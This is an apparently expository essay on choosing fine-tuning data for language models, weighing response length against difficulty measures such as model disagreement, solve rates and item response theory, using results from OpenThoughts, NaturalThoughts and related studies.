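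Poor training settings are common, though. Of ten earlier papers that trained Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 examples, seven used three epochs. With 1,000 examples and a batch size of 128, three epochs give about 24 updates and 15 epochs give about 120. Llama-2-7B did much better with 15. A study that stops at three epochs may be measuring which dataset the model learns from fastest, rather than which one gives the best model after longer training.

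Zhao and colleagues used the same settings for all their sets of 1,000 examples, so their comparison with LIMA was fair in this respect. But they trained the full Alpaca model for three epochs instead of 15, with twice the learning rate, and limited each example to 512 tokens instead of 2,048. These differences could account for part of the 71.0% preference among human readers. Shen used the same settings for every dataset, and the model trained on the 1,000 longest examples still beat the one trained on all of Alpaca, winning 68% of comparisons and losing 20% with GPT-4 as the judge.

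The same problem affects small pretraining experiments. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that a slight increase in the learning rate can reverse which of two datasets looks better. Changing the base model can have a similar effect. When *OpenDataArena* ranked the same datasets by their results on general benchmarks, the rankings for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 had a correlation of −0.32, so datasets that ranked higher for Qwen2.5 tended to rank lower for Qwen3. In maths, however, the correlation was 0.90.

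### Why long answers might be better to learn from

The simplest explanation is that long answers contain more to learn. Training adjusts the student on every token of the response, so a one-word answer gives it very little to learn from. This fits the very poor results from the shortest examples and the success of response ratio. Zhao and colleagues also found that the student's loss fell more slowly on the longest examples, which they take as a sign that these examples are harder to fit and teach more. But LIMA has more than twice as much response text as Alpaca's longest examples, and training on it did not give consistently better results. More text seems to help a lot at first and much less later.

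Selecting long responses also changes the mix of tasks. Shen found that 70% of the instructions in Alpaca's longest 1,000 examples centred on the verbs "write", "generate", "create" or "compose". A student model trained on these examples sees many essays, stories and emails, but very few sentence-classification tasks. That mix may help it with open-ended test prompts, regardless of how long the training responses are. Nobody has separated the effect of task mix from that of length by training on long and short responses to the same instructions, with equal numbers of response tokens.

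The evidence that style matters is stronger. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo criticise and rewrite the responses to the same 1,000 Alpaca instructions, improving their structure, wording and level of detail. The student's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 3.16% to 6.00%, and its average on the four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks rose to 56.4%, just above LIMA's. The instructions hadn't changed and the student's own responses became slightly shorter (1,732 characters instead of 1,810), so neither richer tasks nor a judge's bias toward longer responses can explain the improvement. GPT-3.5-Turbo may have corrected mistakes as well as improving style, but rewriting the responses still helped far more than choosing the longest ones had.

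Length can also affect selection methods that don't use it directly. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compares the examples that several methods pick from the same pool. Responses chosen by IFD, which uses the model's loss, averaged 317 tokens. Those chosen by SelectIT, which uses a model's own ratings and its confidence in them, averaged 115. If one method produces a better student than another, length could be the reason. A developer can check this by training another student on a random set of examples with the same distribution of response lengths.

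## Do questions that draw long answers make better reasoning data?

Questions that draw long answers often make better reasoning data in maths and science. The OpenThoughts experiments compared response length directly with language-model difficulty ratings. Student models trained on the questions that drew the longest responses from a small chat model scored about four points higher in those subjects than those trained on random questions. Difficulty ratings helped less, and neither proxy improved programming scores. It is less clear why length works, because questions that draw long responses are usually harder and also give the student more text to learn from.

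Developers can also use response length to select questions, rather than to sort finished examples by their stored responses. A reference model answers every question, and the developer keeps the questions with the longest responses but discards the responses themselves. A teacher then writes new responses for training.

### How OpenThoughts compared the filters

Guha and colleagues tested each step of their recipe separately, including the choice of questions. For each filter, they selected questions from one subject, had DeepSeek-R1 answer them, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the resulting examples. They tested each trained model on eight benchmarks, three in maths, three in programming and two in science.

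The questions came from the sources that had done best in an earlier round. A language model had written the maths questions, based on an existing set of competition problems. The programming questions came from coding contests and from a forum for code golf, in which people try to write the shortest program that solves a task. The science questions came from a physics forum and organic chemistry textbooks.

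For the difficulty filter, GPT-4o-mini rated each question from 1 to 10, and the team kept the highest-rated ones. The rubric describes each level in terms of contests and gives an example problem for each. In the maths version, level 1 covers beginners' problems from US school contests, level 4 covers mid-range AIME problems, and level 9 covers the hardest problems in a typical International Mathematical Olympiad. Level 10 is for problems too long and tedious even for the Olympiad. The programming version relies more on technique, so a problem that needs one loop is level 1 and a problem that needs binary search is level 3. GPT-4o-mini only has to recognise what kind of contest a problem resembles to rate it, so it doesn't have to solve the problem.

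For the length filter, the team tried three small non-reasoning models as the reference model: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini.

A third filter, AskLLM, is closer to a quality rating. GPT-4o-mini scored each question from 1 to 100 by how much it resembled five good examples, mostly contest-style problems, and differed from five bad ones, such as "Is sodium hydroxide (NaOH) an acid or base?"

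In the table, "all" is the average over the eight benchmarks, and the column beside it is the average over those in the same subject as the training questions.

| Filter | Maths questions: all | Maths | Code questions: all | Code | Science questions: all | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest GPT-4.1-mini responses | 41.9 | 66.0 | 40.5 | 26.8 | 35.9 | 50.9 |
| Longest GPT-4.1-nano responses | 39.4 | 64.5 | 42.2 | 26.6 | 35.6 | 50.2 |
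| Longest GPT-4o-mini responses | 6.8 | 10.2 | 40.8 | 25.6 | 34.9 | 44.3 |
| Highest difficulty rating | 35.5 | 59.3 | 43.0 | 27.7 | 33.5 | 46.4 |
| AskLLM | 36.3 | 58.1 | 41.6 | 28.8 | 35.3 | 47.2 |
| Random choice | 35.2 | 56.6 | 39.7 | 28.6 | 33.8 | 44.6 |

For maths questions, GPT-4.1-mini's response lengths raised the overall average by 6.7 points over random choice, while difficulty ratings raised it by 0.3. Length also won for science questions, where difficulty ratings did slightly worse than random choice overall but somewhat better on the science benchmarks. (The paper's text puts the best filter's gain at 4% for maths and 6% for code, but its tables show 6.7 and 3.3 points.)

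Selecting code questions by difficulty rating produced the student with the best overall average, but that student was slightly worse at programming than the one trained on random questions. Its advantage came entirely from maths and science, and may not last once a developer adds training data in those subjects. In a separate experiment, Guha and colleagues took two programming datasets whose students scored 47.3 and 36.7 on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond. When they mixed each dataset with the same science data, the students trained on the two mixtures both scored 52.7.

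The team chose the maths and science questions for their final dataset by answer length, and the programming questions by difficulty rating. On this evidence, choosing questions by difficulty rating did not improve the student model's programming.

### The filter that ruined a student

Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the maths questions with the longest GPT-4o-mini responses lowered its average score across the eight benchmarks from about 31 to 6.8.

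Guha and colleagues don't explain the collapse. The result appears only in the appendix because the table in the main text lists just the best filters. The same reference model caused no collapse with code or science questions. The training run may have failed, or GPT-4o-mini may have got stuck repeating itself on some odd questions for which R1's responses were also unusable. Looking at a few dozen of the selected examples would probably reveal the cause.

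The team concludes that stronger reference models typically make better length filters. The maths and science results fit that, but on code GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest of the GPT-4.1 models, did better overall than GPT-4.1-mini. The entry for GPT-4.1-mini on code is also uncertain, because the appendix describes that filter as a similarity rating, probably by mistake.

### How much of the gain survives a second run

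The published margins of error, mostly under one point for each average, come from testing the same trained student repeatedly. They don't include the variation from training a new student on a new sample. Other OpenThoughts experiments give some idea of how large that variation is, because the team happened to train on nearly the same data more than once.

The earlier rounds included students trained on unfiltered questions from the same sources. In the round after the filter test, the team used the winning filters again while comparing ways of removing duplicate questions. The details may differ slightly between rounds, but the recipes are close enough to compare. These are the scores on benchmarks in the same subject, for students trained on one response per question:

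| Questions | Random choice | Winning filter | Winning filter, next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (length) | 56.6, 58.8, 60.1 | 66.0 | 59.8, 60.6, 66.0 |
| Science (length) | 44.6, 44.8 | 50.9 | 46.9, 47.5, 49.5 |
| Code (difficulty rating) | 27.3, 28.6 | 27.7 | 26.5 |

Most of the filtered scores are lower the second time. This usually happens when someone picks the best of a dozen or more noisy results, because the top result tends to reflect luck as well as quality. Averaged over all of these runs, the length filter adds about 4.6 points in maths and 4.0 in science, compared with 9.4 and 6.3 in the original test. Filtering by difficulty ratings lowers the programming student model's score by about a point.

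Selecting questions by difficulty rating also seems to have had no detectable effect in maths. The resulting score of 59.3 is within the range of scores from the three random samples.

The ratings did partly track difficulty. On another set of maths problems, R1 solved more than 75% of those GPT-4o-mini had rated level 1 and less than 57% of those it had rated level 10. But R1 would have solved far fewer of the level 10 problems if they had really been harder than olympiad problems, so GPT-4o-mini must have given its top rating to many easier ones.

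### Longer answers to the same question

Guha and colleagues also tested response length while keeping the questions the same. R1 answered each question 16 times, and the team trained one student on the eight longest responses to each question and another on the eight shortest. They compared both with students trained on a random half of the responses and on the full set.

| Responses kept | Maths questions: all | Maths | Code questions: all | Code | Science questions: all | Science |
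|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight longest | 40.5 | 63.9 | 41.0 | 26.9 | 37.5 | 48.8 |
| Eight shortest | 41.1 | 63.7 | 42.0 | 26.5 | 36.2 | 47.5 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 64.8 | 39.8 | 25.1 | 36.5 | 48.8 |
| All 16 | 41.9 | 65.6 | 42.2 | 27.4 | 38.3 | 51.9 |

Longer responses made hardly any difference. The overall average was better with shorter responses for maths and code questions and with longer ones for science, but the gap between the longest and the shortest was never more than 1.3 points.

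This is evidence against the idea that the length filter works simply by giving the student more text, because the longest responses also contain more text. But Hassid and colleagues, among others, found that a model's longest attempts at a question are more often wrong, so extra mistakes may have cancelled out any benefit from the extra reasoning.

Removing long responses hurt performance much more. From 12,000 examples that averaged 11,593 tokens, the team removed every example with a trace longer than 8,192 tokens. The student's average score fell from 51.4 to 42.3, and to 34.2 when the limit was 2,048 tokens. Guha and colleagues take this as evidence that long reasoning is valuable in training data. However, removing the long traces also removed the hardest questions and made the dataset smaller, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of trace length from the effects of question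 difficulty and dataset size.

### Two easy questions in place of one hard one

Two small datasets, s1K and LIMO, encouraged the view that reasoning data should be hard. s1K contains 1,000 problems, chosen for quality, difficulty and diversity from 59,029 problems across 16 sources. LIMO has 817 carefully chosen examples. Models trained on either dataset did very well on maths benchmarks, considering how little data they contain.

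In *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued that hard questions help mainly because they produce long traces. To test this, they built datasets of easier material that matched hard-problem datasets in number of examples and approximate trace length.

They did this in two ways:

- **Several parts.** A model combined four mathematical concepts into a problem with several supposedly easy parts. For comparison, it combined four concepts into a single hard problem.
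- **Joined questions.** Each example contained two unrelated easy questions, such as one about 48 blacksmiths shoeing 60 horses and one about packing 25,197,624 hot dogs in fours. For comparison, each example contained one hard problem, such as finding the angle at which a falling ladder starts to slip.

The results were nearly the same for easy and hard material. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 13.3% after training on questions joined into multi-part problems and 10% after training on single hard problems, a difference of one correct answer. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 33.3% after training on either kind.

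The test with several parts doesn't isolate length, because the "easy" problems may not have been easy. The prompt used to generate them calls for a non-obvious solution path and a point at which solvers must stop and think, and it discourages problems that are difficult only because they have more steps. Shen and colleagues don't report how often any model solved either set, so there is no independent evidence that one was easier.

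The published examples also look faulty. The multi-part problem divides a pentagon into three triangles by drawing perpendiculars from one corner, which doesn't work in general. The hard problem refers to "the quadratic equation" without giving one. Reasoning models write at length about questions that make no sense, which may be why some of these traces were long.

The joined questions are a better test, since the blacksmiths and the hot dogs are clearly easier than the ladder. But joining doubles the number of questions as well as the length of the response. A third dataset, with the same easy questions as separate examples, would show which matters. If it worked equally well, the amount of text would matter rather than the length of each trace.

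The team ran another experiment on length with 300 examples at each of four trace lengths. They describe the four groups as equally difficult. As the traces grew from 1,500 tokens to 12,000, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 87.6% to almost 93%. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 56.9% to just over 63%. The increase was roughly constant for each doubling of length *L*:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_2\!\left(\frac{L}{1{,}500}\right)$$

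Here *a* is the accuracy at 1,500 tokens and *b* is the gain per doubling, about 1.8 points on MATH-500 and 2 on GPQA-Diamond. But the group with the longest traces contains eight times as much text as the group with the shortest. The experiment has no group of 2,400 short examples, which would have matched the 300 longest in total tokens.

Shen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 800 joined examples and 200 ordinary ones. They compared it with published models of the same size, including one trained on s1.1, a version of s1K with traces from R1.

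| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined questions | 95.6 | 50.7 | 53.3 | 71.1 |
| s1.1 | 89.0 | 64.7 | 49.3 | 60.1 |
| LIMO | 94.8 | 57.1 | 49.3 | 66.7 |

The model trained on joined questions led on three of the four tests but was well behind on the 2024 AIME. Simple questions in long examples can train a good reasoning model. These results don't show that difficulty is unimportant, because the datasets also differ in their sources and subjects.

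### Questions on which two models disagree

Many questions have no answer key, so a developer can't calculate a solve rate for them. *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) used disagreement between two models as a substitute. DeepSeek-R1 answered each question after a long reasoning trace, Llama 3.3 70B answered without one, and a small judge model decided whether the two answers agreed. If they didn't, the question counted as difficult.

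The idea is reasonable, since a question that a chat model answers correctly probably doesn't need long reasoning. But two models can also disagree because a question is ambiguous or broken, or because it has several good answers. The 8-billion-parameter judge will make some mistakes too.

The questions came from NaturalReasoning, whose developers had cited response length as evidence of its difficulty. Li and colleagues also tested a filter that uses the length of R1's response. It keeps an example of *l* tokens with probability

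$$p = \left(\frac{l}{5{,}000}\right)^{2.5}.$$

By this formula, a response of 1,000 tokens has a 2% chance of selection, one of 2,500 tokens 18%, and one of 4,000 tokens 57%. Unlike the OpenThoughts filter, this one measures the same responses that the student learns from, so it selects long responses as well as questions that draw them.

The table shows averages over four benchmarks, one in maths and three covering science and general knowledge.

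| Student | Examples | Random choice | Long responses | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 | 46.4 | 47.5 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100,000 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500,000 | 53.5 | 54.4 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10,000 | 52.9 | 53.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100,000 | 54.7 | 55.3 | 55.3 |

Both filters gave small gains at first. Li and colleagues report that the advantage over random choice shrinks as the dataset grows, which makes sense because a larger selection has to include more of the pool. With Llama, though, the gain from length stayed at about one point, while the gain from disagreement turned into a loss at 500,000 examples. That loss may not be real, because two of the four scores behind it are identical to those at 100,000 examples and someone may have copied them by mistake.

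More data helped far more than better selection. Increasing the random sample from 10,000 to 500,000 examples raised Llama's average score by seven points. Careful selection also did little for the smallest datasets, at least outside maths. Llama averaged 44.7 after training on 1,000 random NaturalThoughts examples, compared with 44.9 after training on s1K and 42.4 after training on LIMO, both of which were carefully selected.

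Two other comparisons suggest that length isn't all that matters. The researchers had a model list the reasoning strategies in each trace, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. They chose 10,000 examples that used a variety of strategies. Llama averaged 47.3 after training on these, almost as high as with long responses, although the traces were about as long as those in a random sample. The researchers also had a model rate how much each trace rambled. Training on the most rambling traces gave an average of 45.9, slightly lower than training on randomly chosen ones.

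### Full traces only where they are needed

The best evidence that difficulty itself matters comes from another part of the same study. Li and colleagues trained the student on R1's full trace for questions where the two models disagreed, and on R1's final answer alone for the rest. Only 36% of the examples had a trace, yet Llama scored 38.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 37.6% when every example had one.

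When the researchers chose at random which 40% of examples would keep their traces, the score was 36.7%. Keeping about the same share of full traces, but on the harder questions, raised the score by about two points. The team tested each student 24 times, and the difference is larger than the variation between those tests would explain. However, the result comes from one benchmark and one student model. The harder questions probably also had longer traces, so the comparison doesn't hold the amount of text exactly equal.

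### Evidence for shorter traces

Research from 2026 doesn't consistently favour long traces. *Compress-Distill* (2026) kept the questions the same and had other models rewrite the teacher's traces in fewer words. Students trained on the original traces were more accurate in every combination of teacher, student and training method. The researchers also cut some original traces short to match the number of training tokens in the rewritten ones. The rewritten traces usually worked better than the cut ones, so a trace's content matters as well as its length.

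*Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) reports the opposite tendency. Averaged over three student models, results were slightly better when the training traces had short to medium length limits.

Such findings may be compatible if the best length is intermediate and depends on the task. In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe longer traces as commonly preferred. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who found that accuracy rises with trace length and then falls, and that the best length is greater for harder tasks and smaller for more capable models. Always selecting the longest responses could therefore exceed the best length, especially on easy questions.

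The student's size may matter too. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) compares training on responses to which the student assigns high probability with training on responses to which it assigns low probability. High-probability responses gave faster and steadier early gains, especially in smaller models. Larger models benefited more from low-probability responses with long enough training, but small models often failed to learn from them and produced shallow or repetitive output. The paper doesn't sort responses by length, but its results give some reason to expect that a set of very hard questions will suit some students and not others.

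Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* that, for medical questions, response length was a weaker guide to difficulty than a measure based on only the first 100 tokens of the reasoning trace. They used difficulty ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the standard, so the result shows which measure agrees better with Gemini's ratings, not which better predicts where models fail.

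It is difficult to keep length from influencing selection. Some developers prefer "natural" traces, whose tokens have a high average probability under a model. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that this favours traces with longer steps, because the first token of a step is usually hard to predict. Suppose that token has a loss of 3 and every other token has a loss of 0.3. A step of 10 tokens then averages 0.57 and a step of 30 tokens averages 0.39, so the longer step scores as more natural even if its reasoning is no better.

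### Is it difficulty or something else?

The extra text probably explains only part of the length filter's success, since longer responses to the same question hardly helped the OpenThoughts students. In NaturalThoughts, the student did at least as well with full traces on about a third of the examples as with full traces on all of them. Both results suggest that the choice of questions matters more than the amount of text.

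Difficulty seems to be part of the reason too, but GPT-4o-mini's difficulty ratings gave no clear benefit in maths. One likely explanation is that the ratings were too coarse. The maths questions all came from one source, and judges are poor at ordering similar questions. A ten-level scale also leaves many ties, whereas response length can separate questions with the same rating.

Response length from a chat model is also a narrower measure than difficulty. A chat model mostly writes only the solution, so the length mainly reflects how many steps the solution takes. This filter would rank a routine problem with a page of algebra above the guard puzzle. The most likely explanation for the filter's success is that it selects questions with many steps and discards those that take a line or two. Many multi-step questions are hard for a 7-billion-parameter student, which can make a mistake at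 any step, and R1's responses to them contain more reasoning worth imitating.

This would also help explain the programming results. In code golf the aim is to write the shortest possible program, so a very hard puzzle may have a one-line answer. The length of a program can also reflect how much routine code the task needs.

Using a chat model may also have kept the filter from collecting broken questions, since those mainly lengthen the responses of reasoning models.

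A more decisive test would use two sets of questions with equally long teacher responses, one with a low solve rate and one with a high solve rate. If students trained on the two sets did equally well, difficulty would not matter beyond its effect on length. Shen and colleagues tried something similar but did not measure solve rates.

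## How can difficulty be measured without relying on length?

The most direct way to measure how hard a question is for a model is to have the model answer it several times and count the failures. Pairwise comparisons and probes take less computation because they work from the question's text, but developers still need failure counts to check their results. These counts are noisy when the model makes only a few attempts, and they can be wrong if the answer key has errors.

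### How many attempts does a solve rate need?

Suppose a model's true chance of solving a question is *p*. An estimate from *k* independent attempts has a standard error, or typical distance from the truth, of

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}.$$

For *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 8, the standard error is √(0.25/8), or about 0.18. A model that solves a question half the time has a more than one-in-four chance of getting at most two or at least six of eight attempts right. Halving the standard error takes four times as many attempts, so 32 attempts reduce it to about 0.09.

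The formula is misleading when a model fails every attempt. Putting in an estimate of 0 gives a standard error of 0, as if the result were certain. But a model that solves a question one time in twenty will fail all eight attempts about two times in three. Even at a true solve rate of 30%, it will do so about 6% of the time. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses exactly this rule, calling a question hard if the model fails all eight attempts, easy if it passes them all and medium otherwise. (RLVR is reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers.)

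In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) worked out how much this noise matters, using a small Qwen model and 1,023 competition maths problems. They called a problem hard if its solve rate was at most 10%, then estimated how well two separate evaluations of the same model would agree on which problems are hard. They measured agreement as the number of problems rated hard in both evaluations divided by the number rated hard in at least one.

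| Attempts per problem | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.80 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 (projected) | 0.90 |
| 2,111 (projected) | 0.95 |

The figures would differ for another model or dataset, because they depend on how many problems lie near the cut-off. They also depend on how a developer combines the attempts. Pooling 128 attempts into one solve rate gave an agreement of 0.88, while splitting them into four blocks of 32 and keeping only problems that were hard in every block gave 0.79.

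Chakma and colleagues re-examined an earlier claim that some hard problems are "unlearnable". The procedure behind that claim first discards problems that yielded no reward during training. In the re-examination, this step removed 218 problems, but the model later solved 116 of them at least once in 128 attempts.

Noisy labels don't necessarily harm training. The team trained models with two versions of the difficulty filter, which removed 5% and 28% of the usable training signal. The models' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, although the experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. Eight attempts may therefore be enough to sort a large pool roughly, but not to show that a particular question is beyond a model.

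### What a solve rate of zero can mean

More attempts can distinguish a very low solve rate from zero, but they can't show why a model always fails. The question may be very hard, it may lack necessary information, as the two-trains problem does, or the answer key may be wrong.

A wrong answer key can reverse the order of difficulty. If the key to the guard puzzle gives 36, a weak model that chooses that tempting but wrong answer will have a high solve rate, and a strong model that correctly answers 35 will have a solve rate of zero. When several strong models repeatedly give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is probably wrong. When their answers are scattered, someone has to read the question to check the key.

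Open-ended instructions, such as a request for a birthday poem, have no solve rate because they have no correct answer. Developers can have a judge grade each attempt instead, but this brings back the judge's biases, including any preference for length.

Measuring solve rates also takes a lot of compute. Eight attempts at each of a million questions, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, add up to 80 billion tokens.

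### The error rate of a panel of models

The error rate that Bao and colleagues use as their measure of difficulty depends less on the gaps in any one model's training than a solve rate does. For a panel *M* and a question *q*, it is

$$\hat{D}_M(q) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \mathbf{1}[\text{model } m \text{ answers } q \text{ wrongly}].$$

Their panel has eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answers once, so a question's difficulty can take only nine values and many questions tie.

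The choice of models also matters more than the earlier correlation of 0.52 between two halves of the panel suggested. Across all 35 ways to split the eight models into two groups of four, the correlation on the HARP contest problems ranged from 0.37 to 0.53, with a median of 0.46. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), the median was 0.82. A full panel is more reliable than half of one. Exam researchers use the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate a whole test's reliability from its halves, and applying it to the median of 0.46 gives about 0.63 for the panel of eight.

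### When confidence tracks difficulty

A panel still needs an answer key. A cheaper possibility, which needs no key, is to look at how confident a single model is. Bao and colleagues compared several signs of confidence in one model with the error rate of the other seven:

- **Disagreement across rewordings.** The model answers seven versions of the question, one of them in Chinese. The measure is the share of the 21 possible pairs of answers that don't match.
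- **Semantic entropy.** The model answers the original question seven times, and answers with the same meaning go into one group. If *P*꜀ is the share of answers in group *c*, the entropy is −∑ *P*꜀ log *P*꜀. It is zero when all the answers agree.
- **Token entropy.** This measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over the response.
- **Self-rated difficulty.** The model rates from 1 to 5 how hard the question would be for a strong AI model.

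In one example, Qwen3-8B answered a problem about complex numbers correctly. On the seven rewordings, it answered E twice and A three times, and twice gave no readable answer. The two Es make one matching pair and the three As make three, so 17 of the 21 pairs disagree and the score is 0.81. Six of the eight models had got this problem wrong, so the model's unstable answers were a better sign of the problem's difficulty than its correct answer was.

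The table shows average correlations with the other models' error rate. The last two columns include only problems that the model itself got right.

| Signal | HARP | AMC | HARP, solved | AMC, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement across rewordings | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Self-rated difficulty | 0.47 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Token entropy | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
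| Response length | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

A model's confidence tracked difficulty fairly well when measured by the stability of its answers, but poorly when measured by token probabilities. Confidence was a much weaker guide on problems the model got wrong, where the correlation with difficulty was 0.18 for disagreement across rewordings and 0.14 for semantic entropy. Neither measure would help a developer much in ranking the difficulty of questions that a model can't solve.

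The last row shows that, on HARP, the length of one response was a better guide to difficulty than disagreement among the answers to seven rewordings. The rows cover different numbers of models, but the result is similar when the researchers calculate both measures from the same four models and the same seven responses. Average length then had a correlation of 0.62 with difficulty on HARP, compared with 0.53 for disagreement. On the AMC problems, disagreement had the higher correlation (0.56, against 0.48 for length). The figures for length are well above the 0.35 that Zhao and colleagues found, so the link between length and difficulty may be stronger on some sets of problems than on others.

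Disagreement may also depend partly on length. A response that runs out of tokens may never reach an answer, and a response with no readable answer counts as a disagreement.

These measures also need answers that a program or a judge can match. Seven good birthday poems, for example, will all differ, so an easy request would look difficult.

### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from exam research, where different students may sit different papers. Its simplest version gives each model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*, and assumes that

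$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a model and a question as opponents. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. *RIDE*, which fitted the formula to 35 models' answers to 2,000 maths questions, gives one question a difficulty of 0.60. QwQ-32B has an ability of 2.81, so its predicted chance of answering that question correctly is 90%. Qwen2.5-7B has an ability of −0.54, so its predicted chance is 24%.

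Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prefer this method to a plain failure rate because it considers how capable the failing models are. *RIDE* makes the same argument. But the simple version doesn't use that information if every model answers every question equally often. The best-fitting difficulty for question *j* is the one that satisfies

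$$\sum_i P(\text{model } i \text{ solves question } j) = \text{number of correct answers to question } j.$$

The right-hand side depends only on how many models were correct, so two questions that 13 of 35 models solve get the same difficulty, even if a different 13 solved each one.

In *RIDE*, two questions with 13 correct answers each have difficulties of 0.60 and 0.78, which looks like a counterexample. However, its developers added answers from 400 simulated models before fitting, and random variation in those answers could easily produce the gap. Without the simulated models, the fitted difficulties and the plain error rate each had a correlation of 0.336 with human ratings. With the simulated models, the correlation for the fitted difficulties was 0.342.

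Item response theory is more useful when the data are uneven. Suppose only strong models have tried question A, only weak models have tried question B, and half of the attempts at each succeeded. Their error rates are equal, but a fitted item response model will rate A as harder, as long as both groups have also tried some of the same questions. More complex versions account for which models solved a question, but in *RIDE*'s tests they were no better at predicting missing answers.

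These correlations may be low partly because the human ratings use a scale designed for competition maths and don't record how many people solved each problem.

Using only the 11 Qwen models lowered the correlation to 0.28. *RIDE* attributes the drop to the small number of models, but related models probably also share many of the same weaknesses. Sun and colleagues found that 12 models were enough for stable estimates when they deliberately chose models of very different ability, with sizes from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. Variety may therefore matter more than the number of models, though these studies didn't compare 11 related models with 11 unrelated ones.

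The method can't score a new synthetic question until models have tried to answer it, and collecting those answers can take a lot of compute. *RIDE* collected 70,000 answers, and Sun and colleagues had each model attempt each question up to 32 times.

### Choosing partly solved questions

Reinforcement learning produces solve rates as a by-product. A common method, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question. If all the attempts are right or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. With *k* attempts and a solve rate of *p*, the chance of a mixed result is

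$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k.$$

For eight attempts, this is 99% at a solve rate of 50%, but only 34% at 5% or 95%.

Many pipelines therefore select questions that the model solves some of the time. *DARE* (2026) describes a direct approach, in which the current model attempts every question and the pipeline keeps those with a failure rate near 50%. A common alternative, dynamic sampling, has the model attempt more questions than needed and discards those where every attempt has the same result. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) points out that this kind of filtering greatly increases the number of responses the model has to generate.

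Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models*, try to predict which questions will give mixed results before the model attempts them. The method works like this:

1. It treats each question as unsolved, partly solved or fully solved.
2. From past attempts, it estimates how likely the question is to move from one state to another as the model improves.
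3. Before each training step, it selects the questions most likely to be partly solved.
4. After the model attempts them, it updates its estimates and gives older results less weight.

The table shows average scores on five maths benchmarks for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with the number of responses each generated during training.

| Selection | 1.5B model | Responses | 7B model | Responses |
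|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.6 | 737,000 | 59.3 | 287,000 |
| Dynamic sampling | 52.0 | 2,933,000 | 62.4 | 1,147,000 |
| Predictive sampling | 52.1 | 737,000 | 63.1 | 287,000 |

Predictive sampling matched or slightly beat dynamic sampling with a quarter of the responses. In the maths runs, both methods chose longer questions than random selection did, and the chosen questions got slightly longer as training went on. The models' responses were longer as well. Mao and colleagues explain that harder questions tend to be longer. A selection method can therefore favour longer questions and responses without measuring length.

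Choosing questions the model solves only some of the time also tends to exclude broken ones, since their solve rate is usually zero. But it excludes very hard questions too, until the model improves enough to solve them occasionally. Excluding them makes sense when the model learns from its own attempts, but a student model that imitates a teacher may still learn from questions it never solves.

### Solve rates and length compared directly

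Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) tested in *ThinkPrior* whether other models' results can identify useful questions before training, using 250 competition maths problems and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows how well three measures correlated with that model's solve rate over 32 attempts. The last column covers only the 76 problems that had more than an 80% chance of giving mixed results.

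| Measure | All 250 problems | 76 useful problems |
|---|---|---|
| Item response theory, from other models' answers | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Small model's solve rate, 16 attempts | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Small model's reasoning length | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Length was the weakest measure, although the comparison isn't quite fair because the lengths came from a model with 0.6 billion parameters and the solve rates from one with 3 billion. Most of the information in length came from whether the small model had reached its token limit. Among finished responses, length was a poor indicator of difficulty.

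Ranking by solve rate initially put 21 of the 76 useful problems near the bottom, because the small model got either every attempt right or every attempt wrong on each of them. Better difficulty estimates didn't clearly produce a better final model. Accuracy on the test problems averaged 59.3% with item response theory, 58.2% with length and 56.1% with solve rates, over only three training runs each.

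### Checking a rating or length filter

Measuring solve rates for a whole dataset may take too much compute, but a developer can measure them for a sample and use the results to test a proxy that needs less. It is useful to check whether the proxy still tracks solve rates among questions that drew responses of similar length.

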